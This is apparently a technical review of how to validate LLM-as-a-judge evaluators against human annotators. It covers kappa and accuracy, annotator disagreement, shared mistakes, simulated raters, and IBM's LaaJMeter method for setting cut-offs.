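Across six models and ten datasets, raw accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model passed the test. GPT-4o passed on a task that sorts word associations into 16 types, although it matched the majority label on only 38% of items. It failed on comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, where it matched 68%. Pairs of people agreed on 33% of items in the word task and 66% in the chatbot task. The smaller number of chatbot comparisons, about 82 per annotator against 172 items in the word task, probably contributed to the failure, because a judge is less likely to reach significance on fewer items. Failing the test therefore does not prove that a judge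 is worse than a person.

A poor judge can also pass the test. If most items have the same label, most comparisons are ties, and ties favour the judge. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency are 5 out of 5, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always answered 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. A developer could also help a poor judge pass by recruiting poor annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the inter-annotator agreement and describe the annotators.

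They also adapt the test for a developer with a single expert. The tax company could ask several bookkeepers to label answers its accountant has already labelled, then test whether the judge or a bookkeeper matches the accountant more often. In the formula, the accountant's factor (2e − 1) shrinks the judge's kappa and a bookkeeper's kappa equally, so the company can compare the two without knowing e. The result would help the company decide whether the judge or a bookkeeper should label the remaining answers. The test would not measure the accountant's accuracy, and careless bookkeepers would make almost any judge look good.

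### High agreement with few errors caught

A judge can match a panel of people on overall agreement and still miss most of what a developer wants it to find. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied benchmarks of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Some pairs have bad labels, meaning that native speakers do not prefer the intended sentence. They asked how many people it takes to find these pairs as well as a model does.

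Their English data come from BLiMP, where about 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For each pair, they shuffled the judges and used the first one, three and five as panels. They scored the panels and the models against the remaining 14 to 16 people, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. A model's equivalent panel size is the largest panel that does no better than the model on F1, which combines the share of bad labels found with the share of flagged pairs that are bad.

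| | Agreement with reference | Bad labels found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 47% | 0.239 |
| Three people | 0.919 | 46% | 0.331 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 44% | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing a sentence | 0.953 | 9% | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence | 0.901 | 39% | 0.254 |

When Gemini chose between the two sentences, it agreed with the reference more often than five people did, but found only 9% of the bad labels. Only 19 of the 348 pairs had bad labels, so a program that always accepted the intended sentence would reach about 94% agreement and find none of them. Gemini was better at finding them when it rated each sentence separately, but it still matched only one person, not a panel of three. None of the seven model set-ups matched more than one person. With only 19 bad labels, the estimate is imprecise, and the interval for the difference between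 the best model and the three-person panel includes zero. On a larger Quebec French dataset with 112 bad labels, the best model again matched one person but not three.

The judge models' mistakes also followed a pattern. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the benchmarks in both languages. Among pairs with good labels, those that Gemini's ratings had wrongly flagged were 18.9 percentage points harder for these models than the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs would remove many of the items that expose the models' weaknesses and so raise their scores. An agreement score does not reveal this, because it depends on how many mistakes a judge makes, not which ones.

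### Annotators who share a mistake

The formula infers expert accuracy from agreement between experts, which works only if they make their mistakes independently. Two accountants who both learned an outdated tax rule will make the same mistakes when they apply it. Their high kappa would make both look accurate, and a judge that applied the current rule would look worse than either.

Narayanan's study of the SummEval summaries shows how large this problem can be. Across the four qualities that people rated, the judge's correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A better judge would not have closed this gap. As Narayanan increased the model's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but with the crowdworkers it never exceeded 0.053. The experts' own average predicted the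 crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

The human baseline does not reveal the problem here. On coherence, for instance, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers, but neither figure shows which group was rating the right thing.

Narayanan suggests checking whether the annotators' ratings differ between the things the developer wants to compare. The crowdworkers' ratings barely varied between summarisation systems, so they fail this check for a judge that will rank systems. Ratings can pass and still be wrong, but the check identifies a problem that high reliability hides.

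### Items with more than one reasonable label

So far we have assumed that each item has one true label, even if nobody knows it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine items for which a single rater would accept more than one label as reasonable. For example, an accountant might accept either "pass" or "fail" for a tax answer that is correct for nearly everyone but leaves out a rare exception. Raters usually have to choose one label anyway, and people and models may choose differently.

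The single choices don't show how many labels each rater would have accepted. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half call it harmless. Each rater may be sure of their label, or every rater may find both labels reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices determine the sets of acceptable labels only when the instructions specify what to choose if several labels apply. Without such a rule, infinitely many patterns of acceptable labels fit the same data, and collecting more single choices does not help.

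They tested how this affects the choice of judge, using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it made practical decisions, such as which outputs to filter. Judges chosen by agreement on single labels performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets of acceptable labels. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight models by agreement on single labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh, even though it was the best judge when sets of acceptable labels were compared.

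These results depend on which labels the human raters would have accepted besides the one they chose. The datasets recorded only single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the other acceptable labels, and they tried a range of possibilities. When they assumed that raters rarely found a second label reasonable, the best measure based on single choices did nearly as well as the comparison of sets. The 30% is therefore a worst case rather than a typical result of choosing a judge.

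The simplest remedy is to write the missing rule. The tax company could add a "maybe" label for answers that an accountant could defend either way, or instruct raters to fail any answer that omits an exception. If it has already collected one label per item, it can ask raters to mark every acceptable label on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

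### Unanimous and contested items

Developers sometimes divide the items by how well the annotators agreed, to see whether the judge does better on clear cases or disputed ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that when judges appear to outperform people on disputed items, much of the advantage comes from how the comparison is made. They reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks, in which people and models rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of a change).

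Part of the problem is the majority-vote mismatch from the website study. The original benchmarks score the judge against the median of several people's ratings, but compare that score with how well individual people agree with each other. He and colleagues instead held out each person in turn and scored that person against the median of the others. The figures below are Krippendorff's alphas for the best judge from each original study.

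| | Judge against the median | People against one another | Held-out person against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, explaining why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge scores higher than the people in every row of the usual comparison. It scores lower than the held-out person on both full datasets, although the readability gap is not statistically significant. On contested messages, its lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer significant. The best original judges scored below the held-out person on all three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on them.

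Even with a fairer target, selecting contested items skews the comparison between the judge and people. An item counts as contested because these particular people disagreed about it, so their agreement on contested items is bound to be low. The judge's ratings weren't used to select the items, so its agreement isn't lowered in the same way. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's content ratings had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating, while agreement between people was close to zero.

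To test whether this lead meant anything, He and colleagues held out one of the three human raters and scored that person as if they were the judge, calling a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed. This human judge also appeared to beat the human raters, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so it is not evidence that the model judges better than humans do.

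Selection has the opposite effect on unanimous items. The annotators agree perfectly on these by definition, so a judge that makes even one mistake falls short of the baseline. A developer who drops contested items to get "clean" labels therefore sets a standard that a competent new annotator would also fail. With six or more annotators, one group can sort the items and another can supply the baseline, which removes the problem. He et al. did this for the commit messages, and GPT-4's lead on the contested ones fell to 0.03.

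### What a baseline can justify

If a judge matches a held-out annotator on the same items and against the same kind of target, a developer can reasonably use it in place of one more annotator from that group, on similar items. But the judge is then only as good as the annotators. In Au and Noronha's study, both the judge and the annotators were probably wrong on 15% to 20% of responses. A company that could tolerate errors on only 5% of its tax answers would have to reject a judge of that quality, and the annotators too. Conversely, a judge that is clearly worse than an accountant may still be good enough to pick out answers for an accountant to check. The accuracy a company needs depends on the consequences of mistakes, which human agreement doesn't measure.

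Without a baseline, the company can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors. Finding out takes a fair number of second labels. In the example with equally common labels, a kappa of 0.60 between the judge and one accountant is consistent with any judge accuracy from 0.80 to 1.00. If a second, equally accurate accountant labels 50 of the same answers and the two accountants reach a kappa of 0.64, the range for the judge narrows to about 0.82 to 0.96. With 100 shared answers and the same kappa, it narrows to about 0.84 to 0.93. These ranges allow only for sampling error in the 0.64.

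## Simulated raters of known accuracy

Without second labels, the tax company can still set a cut-off by starting from the accuracy it needs. It can simulate a judge with exactly that accuracy by taking a list of true labels and adding mistakes. It can then calculate the simulated judge's kappa and use that as the cut-off for the real judge.

Psychologists developed this method for people who code behaviour from video, where nobody knows the true labels either. In *KappaAcc*, Bakeman (2022) argues that researchers should ask whether their observers are accurate enough rather than relying on the size of kappa.

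### From kappa to accuracy

The calculation uses equations that William Gardner published in 1995. They need the number of codes (the labels an observer can choose from), how common each code truly is, and how often each observer assigns the right one. The probability that the first observer assigns code i to an event and the second assigns code j is

u_ij = Σ_k ρ_i|k × σ_j|k × π_k

Here π_k is the share of events whose true code is k, ρ_i|k is the probability that the first observer assigns code i to such an event, and σ_j|k is the probability that the second assigns code j. The formula multiplies the two probabilities because the observers make their mistakes independently, and it sums over every possible true code. Calculating u_ij for all pairs of codes gives the agreement table the observers would produce on average, and kappa is calculated from that table.

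Suppose two observers are each right 85% of the time, and the codes are equally common. With two codes, both observers are right on 0.85² = 72.25% of events and both are wrong on 0.15² = 2.25%. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong code to choose. With ten codes, observers who are both wrong rarely choose the same code.

| Equally common codes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
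|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The observers are equally accurate in every row, but their agreement would be "moderate" with two codes and "substantial" with ten on the Landis and Koch scale. Kappa also falls when some codes are rare. If there were two codes and one applied to only 10% of events, the same observers would reach a kappa of 0.26. *Detecting sequential patterns and determining their reliability with fallible observers* (Bakeman et al., 1997) describes both effects. Many LLM judges only pass or fail an answer, so they get the lowest kappa for a given accuracy.

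KappaAcc is a free program that runs the calculation backwards. The user enters the table of counts from two real observers, and the program does the following:

1. It takes the number of codes from the table.
2. It estimates how common each code truly is by averaging the two observers' shares for that code.
3. It assumes that both observers are equally accurate, that their accuracy is the same for every code, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong codes.
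4. It finds the accuracy at which simulated observers would reach the kappa that the real ones reached.

In Bakeman's example, two observers made 120 judgments with five codes and agreed on 69% of them, for a kappa of 0.61. The program estimates that they were 82% accurate, slightly below the target of 85%. With the same code frequencies, observers who were 85% accurate would have a kappa of 0.66, which would be the cut-off for this coding scheme.

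Someone still has to choose the target accuracy. Bakeman calls any choice arbitrary but suggests 85% or 90% as reasonable goals, and cites Gardner's view that 80% is discouragingly low but perhaps typical for some social behaviour. A required accuracy is still easier to argue about than a required kappa, because the tax company can estimate the cost of getting one answer in ten wrong but can't easily put a cost on a kappa of 0.66.

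Two of the program's assumptions cause problems for LLM judges. One is its estimate of how common each code is, because raters who make mistakes overstate the frequency of a rare label. If 5% of answers are bad, two raters who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.25, but each rejects 14% of answers. KappaAcc takes 14% as the true share and therefore estimates their accuracy at about 82% instead of 90%. Percent agreement avoids this error. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy*, which models raters' choices as a mixture of accuracy and random error, shows that observed agreement depends only on accuracy and the number of categories. Two such raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers at any prevalence, so their accuracy can be correctly estimated at 90% from their agreement.

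The assumption of equal accuracy is a bigger problem. Gardner's equations allow a separate accuracy for each observer, but Bakeman considers this needlessly complicated. Assuming equal accuracy is reasonable for two observers with the same training, but an LLM judge and an accountant don't share a background like that, so a single estimate can be wrong for both.

When an agreement score has no convenient formula, researchers have to generate artificial data. *Observer agreement for timed-event sequential data* (Bakeman, Quera and Gnisci, 2008) simulated observers who log when events start and stop. Its program created a true record and an imperfect observer's version of it, and ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with observers who were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate. The paper compared five ways of calculating agreement. Counting near-misses of a few seconds as agreement raised kappa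 by 0.06 on average, although the observers were no more accurate. A cut-off from a simulation therefore applies only to the exact agreement measure that the simulation used.

### 4,900 simulated evaluators

*Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) used artificial data to set a threshold for a real task, then applied the threshold to real people. The task was to watch a video of someone moving rubber blocks between two compartments of a box and record when the person grasped and released each block. Three experts each made 300 time measurements, which the researchers averaged into one reference set.

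They then simulated evaluators by adding mistakes to the reference measurements. They drew each mistake from a normal distribution. Its mean was the evaluator's systematic error, which shifted every measurement in the same direction, and its standard deviation was the evaluator's random error, which scattered the measurements around that shift. Both errors ranged from zero to six video frames (about 0.2 seconds) in steps of one frame, which gave 7 × 7 = 49 types of evaluator. They simulated each type 100 times, for 4,900 sets of 300 measurements.

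For every set they calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the simulated evaluator and the reference, and the percent error in the outcome they wanted to measure, the total time of 50 events from the fastest part of the test. They chose that part because its events were so short that small timing mistakes produced large percentage errors. Alpha ranged from 0.854 to 0.998 and the percent error from 0 to 39.4%.

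The same alpha could go with very different errors. Percent error rose almost in step with systematic error (a correlation of 0.997) and had practically no relation to random error (−0.025), because random mistakes cancel out when 50 times are added together. Alpha fell with both. At any given alpha, the largest percent error therefore came from evaluators with only systematic error, and the researchers fitted a curve to those points:

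alpha = 1 − 0.637 × x^1.76

where x is the percent error written as a fraction. Read in reverse, the curve gives an upper bound on the error for each value of alpha.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Largest expected error |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 6% |
| 0.985 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 35% |

Beckler and colleagues set the maximum tolerable error at 12%, which gave a threshold of 0.985. They called the usual 0.8 rule "egregiously permissive" for this task. That rule would allow an error of about 52% if the curve continues down to 0.8, which is below the average alpha of every simulated evaluator.

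Five newly trained evaluators then did the task. All had an alpha above 0.9, so all would have passed the conventional 0.8 rule. One had an alpha of 0.918 but an error of 22%, and failed the new threshold. This is the study's best evidence for the method, because the conventional rule would have accepted that evaluator's measurements.

The threshold also has a drawback that Beckler and colleagues don't discuss. Another evaluator in their plots has an error of only 6.5%, about half the permitted error, but an alpha of 0.977, which also falls below 0.985. The curve describes the worst case, in which all mistakes point the same way, so a threshold based on it rejects people whose mistakes mostly cancel out.

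Random mistakes do little harm if the tax company only wants the average score of 1,000 answers on a ten-point scale, because they mostly cancel out. If it uses the scores to decide which answers to withhold from customers, each mistake affects somebody. A simulation for that purpose should measure the error on each answer.

To check whether the threshold depended on the video, the researchers repeated the simulation with a different participant and a different evaluator's measurements as the reference. The new curve was nearly identical to the first for errors up to 10%, and at 12% it gave a threshold of 0.983. They conclude that one model is enough for all uses of the same test, though two videos are limited evidence for this. They also expect that a participant with impaired movement might need a new model, because their times would be much longer.

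The reference set only has to look like typical data. It need not be correct, because the simulation treats it as the truth and measures all errors against it. Beckler and colleagues point out that researchers could even invent it. For labels instead of times, they suggest varying the probability of a mistake. The tax company could therefore invent 1,000 labels, 20% of them "fail", and flip a chosen share to simulate a judge of known accuracy.

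To assess real evaluators, Beckler and colleagues compared the five trainees with the average of three experts, which they had to assume was close to the truth. The company's only reference is one accountant, who also makes mistakes, so the company has to simulate the accountant as well.

### A judge checked against one expert

Suppose that 20% of the answers are bad, and that a judge and an expert each label good and bad answers equally accurately. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the expert 95%, the expected counts for 1,000 answers are as follows:

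| | 200 bad answers | 800 good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 200 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 171 | 800 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 4 | 175 |
| Only the judge rejects | 200 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 9 | 800 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 76 | 85 |
| Only the expert rejects | 200 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 19 | 800 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 36 | 55 |
| Both pass | 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 | 800 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 684 | 685 |

The company would see only the last column. The judge and the expert agree on 175 + 685 = 860 answers, so Po is 0.86. The judge rejects 260 answers and the expert 230, which makes Pe = 0.26 × 0.23 + 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.63. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.62. The same steps with other accuracies give this table:

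| Judge accuracy | Expert accuracy | Po | Pe | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.644 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.630 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.770 | 0.597 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.710 | 0.576 | 0.32 |

An 80%-accurate judge reaches a kappa of 0.49 when compared with a perfect expert. A 90%-accurate judge reaches only 0.45 when compared with an expert who is right 85% of the time. A company that observes a kappa of 0.47 can't tell which of these judges it has.

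Setting a cut-off therefore requires assuming a range for the expert's accuracy. If the company requires 90% accuracy and thinks its accountant is right on 85% to 100% of answers, a 90%-accurate judge could have an expected kappa from 0.45 to 0.72, and an 80%-accurate judge from 0.32 to 0.49. These ranges overlap, so no cut-off reliably separates the two judges. If the company can justify a narrower range of 90% to 95% for the accountant, the expected kappa is 0.53 to 0.62 for the 90%-accurate judge and 0.37 to 0.43 for the 80%-accurate one, and a cut-off of about 0.48 separates them. The ranges stop overlapping once the accountant is right at least 87.5% of the time.

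Calculations like these can also show when a threshold is too high even for a perfect judge. Such a judge would reach only 0.60 with an expert who is right 85% of the time, so a developer who required "substantial" agreement, which starts at 0.61, would on average reject it.

For other prevalences, the whole calculation reduces to one formula. Let p be the prevalence of bad answers and let P be (2a − 1)(2e − 1), where a is the judge's accuracy and e the expert's. Then

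κ = 4p(1 − p)P / (1 − (1 − 2p)²P)

When the labels are equally common (p = 0.5), this reduces to κ = P. At every prevalence, kappa depends on the two accuracies only through their product P, so a more accurate expert can offset a less accurate judge.

#### Unequal mistakes on good and bad answers

The table assumes that the judge handles good and bad answers equally well, which the tax judge did not. Consider three judges that are all right on 90% of answers at 20% prevalence, each scored against a perfect expert:

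| Bad answers rejected | Good answers passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97.5% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 87.5% | 0.74 |

A judge that misses 40% of bad answers has a kappa only 0.07 lower than one that misses 10%. A company that cares mainly about bad answers should therefore simulate a judge that barely meets its separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity.

#### Variation between samples

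The kappas in the main table are also averages over many samples, and the kappa from any one sample can fall well above or below the average. For a 90%-accurate judge and a 95%-accurate expert, Bland's approximate formula gives a standard error of 0.07 with 200 answers, so about 95% of such samples would give a kappa between 0.49 and 0.75. If the company set its cut-off at exactly 0.62, roughly half of judges with the required accuracy would fail by chance. The company can see this spread directly by simulating many samples of the size it plans to label.

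### Mistakes in common

The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that the judge and the accountant make errors independently. Some tax answers are hard for everybody to grade, perhaps because they depend on an obscure exception, and both will tend to get those wrong. If the accountant also wrote the grading instructions in the judge's prompt, any misunderstanding of the rules would affect both sets of labels.

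In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier simulation studies of agreement statistics treated raters as independent. Raters' decisions can be correlated, for example when two doctors both struggle with the same tumour image or are misled by the same feature. The simulation first makes each rater either certain or uncertain about an item. A certain rater is always right, while an uncertain one guesses and is wrong with a fixed probability. One correlation controls how often the two raters are uncertain about the same items, and a second controls how often they guess right or wrong together. The raters are independent when both correlations are zero.

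With two labels, raters who are both wrong always agree, so each shared mistake looks like a success. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%. In 1,000 answers, the judge makes 200 mistakes and the expert 50. The number of disagreements is 200 + 50 minus twice the number of answers both get wrong.

Suppose the expert mislabels 50 of 1,000 answers and the judge mislabels 200. If their mistakes are independent, they have 0.20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 in common. Now suppose a quarter of the answers are hard. The expert gets a fifth of the hard answers wrong and none of the easy ones. The judge gets half of the hard answers wrong and a tenth of the easy ones. They still make 50 and 200 mistakes, but they now have 250 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 25 in common. In the worst case, the judge repeats all 50 of the expert's mistakes and makes 150 others.

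| | Mistakes in common | Agreement | Kappa | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10 | 77% | 0.43 | 80% |
| The same answers are hard for both | 25 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
| The judge repeats every expert mistake | 50 | 85% | 0.63 | 80% |

These figures assume the mistakes fall on good and bad answers in proportion to their numbers, so Pe stays at 0.597. Every ten extra shared mistakes then raise kappa by 0.05. The judge in the last row scores slightly higher than a 90%-accurate judge with independent mistakes, which reaches 0.62 with the same expert. A company with a cut-off of 0.60 would accept both judges, although one makes twice as many mistakes.

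The error can also make the judge look worse than it is. A language model may misjudge different answers than a person would, for instance by misreading a table that no accountant would misread. If the judge and the expert had no mistakes in common, kappa would be 0.38, lower than under independence.

The company can include this uncertainty in its simulation by varying how many of the expert's mistakes the judge repeats. With a 95%-accurate expert, a cut-off of 0.55 would on average exclude the 80%-accurate judge even if it repeated half of the expert's mistakes, and would still admit the 90%-accurate judge with independent mistakes. But it would admit the 80%-accurate judge if that judge repeated nearly all of the expert's mistakes. The company has to guess the amount of overlap, because one expert's labels don't show which agreements are shared mistakes.

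Tian and colleagues use their simulation differently, to compare nine agreement statistics. They count correlated decisions as part of the true agreement that a good statistic should capture. This makes sense for measuring agreement, but it means that a better agreement statistic won't solve the company's problem, because the judge in the last row really does agree with the expert on 85% of answers.

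### A second label on part of the sample

A second expert who labels only part of the sample can still narrow the range of expert accuracy. In *Lag sequential analysis of offensive efficiency in women's wheelchair basketball*, for example, one observer coded all the recorded sequences of play and a second coded 10% of them, which the paper describes as common practice.

Suppose the accountant has labelled 400 answers and a second, equally accurate accountant labels a random selection of them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share e² + (1 − e)² of answers, where e is the accuracy of each. Solving for e gives

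e = (1 + √(2Po − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 90% of answers, each is right about 95% of the time. The 90% is uncertain when the sample is small, so the table below shows the expert accuracy and expected kappa at each end of its 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Prevalence is again 20%.

| Second labels | Plausible expert accuracy | Kappa of a 90%-accurate judge | Kappa of an 80%-accurate judge |
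|---|---|---|---|
| None, range assumed | 0.85–1.00 | 0.45–0.72 | 0.32–0.49 |
| 40 answers, 36 agreements | 0.87–0.98 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.34–0.46 |
| 100 answers, 90 agreements | 0.90–0.97 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.38–0.45 |

When 40 answers have a second label, the ranges for the two judges just stop overlapping. With 100, there is a gap from 0.45 to 0.54, and the company could reasonably set its cut-off at 0.50. Some judges will still be wrongly accepted or rejected, because a judge's kappa has a standard error of about 0.05 with 400 answers. But the company has evidence of expert accuracy, which it previously had to assume.

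If the accountants may differ in accuracy, the company can use the judge's labels on the same 100 answers to solve for all three accuracies, as with Au and Noronha's annotators. Using 2Po − 1 in place of kappa makes the method work at any prevalence. If the accountants agree with each other on 90 answers and the judge agrees with each of them on 86, then 2a − 1 for the judge is √(0.72 × 0.72 / 0.80) = 0.80, so its accuracy a is about 90%. This calculation assumes that all three make their mistakes independently.

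The company should choose the answers for the second accountant at random. If it sent only those on which the judge and the first accountant disagree, the second accountant would never see the mistakes that the judge and the first accountant share, because those are all among the answers on which they agree.

Having a second expert label a random sample of the answers can reveal some of this overlap. The 80%-accurate judge that repeats all of the first expert's mistakes agrees with that expert on 85% of answers, but would agree on only 77% with an equally accurate second expert whose mistakes are independent. A gap like this suggests that the judge shares some of the first expert's mistakes, although it could also mean that the second expert is less accurate. With 100 answers, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the company would want a few hundred before drawing conclusions.

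The second accountant may also share the first one's mistakes. Two accountants who are each right 90% of the time and share half their mistakes would also agree on 90% of answers. The formula would give their accuracy as 95%, and the company would set its cut-off too high. A second accountant from another firm, with different training, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes than a colleague from the same office.

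## LaaJMeter: simulated judges for tasks without human labels

The tax company's cut-offs all depended on having an accountant's labels for some of the answers. A developer with no human labels can't calculate a kappa at all and has to find some other measurement that good judges pass and bad ones fail. LaaJMeter, which Amram and colleagues at IBM Research published in August 2025, uses simulated judges to look for such measurements and to set cut-offs for them. (LaaJ is short for LLM-as-a-judge.)

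The group's own judges grade translations of code from an old programming language into a modern one. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that helps IBM test a tool for translating COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, into Java. Proving that two programs do the same thing is impossible in general, and expert review is too slow for large, frequent tests. The judge is quick but unreliable. In a worked example, it found one of three planted faults and reported a problem that did not exist. It gave the translation 5 out of 7, which means "mostly accurate".

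### Simulated items, models and judges

In LaaJMeter, a model is only a list of true scores, and a judge is a list of the same scores with errors added. The developer builds them in four steps:

1. Choose the number of test items. The items have no content.
2. Give each item a true score, which stands for the quality of an imaginary model's output on that item. This list is the base model.
3. Create better and worse models by raising or lowering the base model's scores.
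4. Create judges of different quality by adding larger or smaller errors to the true scores.

The developer then applies a measurement to every simulated judge and checks whether the better judges get better results. If they do, the developer can apply the same measurement to the real judge and compare its result with theirs.

For code translation, Amram and colleagues used 100 items, a typical size for their benchmarks. They used the 0-to-30 scale of a judge they had already built and drew the base model's true scores from the distribution of that judge's scores.

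LaaJMeter created a slightly better model by raising each item's score by 1 with probability p and otherwise lowering it by 1, keeping scores between 0 and 30. It set p so that the average score rose by half a point. Away from the ends of the scale, p is 0.75, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Each new model is therefore worse than the one before it on about a quarter of the items, much as a real new version can be better overall and still make new mistakes. Twenty steps up and 20 steps down gave 41 models, including the original. The distance between two models is the number of steps between them, so the average scores of models at distance 4 differ by two points.

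There are ten judges. Twenty of the items are easy, and every judge scores them with only small errors. The other 80 form ten groups of eight, each representing a feature, such as an uncommon command, that some judges handle badly. Judge 1 has trouble with one randomly chosen group, judge 2 with two, and so on up to judge 10, which has trouble with all ten. The scores are as follows:

- On an item that the judge handles well, the score is the true score plus random noise from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
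- On an item in a troublesome group, the score is the true score plus a bias from N(0, 2) and noise from N(0, 5). The judge has one bias for the whole group, which is the same for every model, but the noise is new for every model and item.

The published results fit a standard deviation of 5, though the notation N(0, 5) could also mean a variance of 5. With a standard deviation of 5, judge 1's scores are off by about 1.1 points on average, judge 3's by 1.6 and judge 10's by 3.6.

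### Three measurements

The simulation covers three measurements. For the real judge, the developer needs two models whose outputs the judge can score on the same items, preferably with some idea of how much better one of them is. These are the results for four of the ten judges:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 3 | Judge 5 | Judge 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test p-value, distance 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
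| t-test p-value, distance 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| t-test p-value, distance 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Kendall's tau, distance 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Kendall's tau, distance 10 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Ordering test, distance 1 | 64.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 57.2% |
| Ordering test, distance 4 | 83.2% | 79.7% | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Ordering test, distance 10 | 94.4% | 92.2% | 88.4% | 79.9% |

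The t-test checks whether the judge gives the better model a higher average score than chance would explain. At distance 1, no judge reaches the usual standard of p below 0.05. At distance 4, every judge does, including judge 10, because random errors largely cancel out over 100 items. Amram and colleagues conclude that the t-test is unsuitable for evaluating judges. It does separate the judges at distance 2, where judges 1 to 5 have p-values below 0.05 and judge 10 has 0.13, but a developer would have to know that the models were two steps apart.

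Kendall's tau usually compares a judge's scores with a person's. Here it compares the judge's scores for one model with its scores for the other. Some items are hard for every model, so a good judge should give them low scores both times, and the two lists should have a similar order. Noise scrambles the order and lowers tau. At distance 1, tau falls steadily from 0.79 for judge 1 to 0.48 for judge 10. Tau depends much less on distance, dropping only to 0.68 for judge 1 and 0.45 for judge 10 at distance 10. Amram and colleagues therefore recommend tau, since a developer rarely knows exactly how far apart two real models are.

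The ordering test is the share of items on which the judge scores the better model's output at least as high as the other's. It also ranks the judges correctly, but it depends heavily on the distance between the two models. Judge 3 gets 79.7% at distance 4 and judge 10 gets 79.9% at distance 10, so a developer who observes 80% could have either judge. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 75% at distance 1, because the better model's output really is worse on a quarter of the items.

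The simulated bias doesn't worsen a judge's result on any of the three measurements. A judge that scores a group of items two points too high does so for both models, so the bias cancels out in the t-test and the ordering test. It raises tau, because it moves the same items up or down in both lists. A calculation that uses LaaJMeter's error distributions, and assumes the true scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 6.2, reproduces the published tau values to within about 0.04. In the same calculation, tripling the bias raises judge 10's tau at distance 1 from 0.48 to 0.56, even though it makes the judge less accurate.

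### The cut-off of 0.70

Amram and colleagues suggest that a tau of about 0.70 is enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones, even if the developer knows the distance only roughly. According to their own results, these judges would pass:

| Distance between models | Judges with tau of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 and 2 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 |
| 9 or 10 | None |

Judge 3 passes when the models are one point apart on average and fails when they are a point and a half apart. Distance therefore matters near the cut-off, even though it affects tau much less than the difference between judges 1 and 10 does. Models that are far apart have true scores in different orders, so even a perfect judge has a tau below 1. By the same calculation as before, a perfect judge would have a tau of about 0.91 at distance 1 and 0.74 at distance 10, and would fail the cut-off once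 the models were about 14 steps apart.

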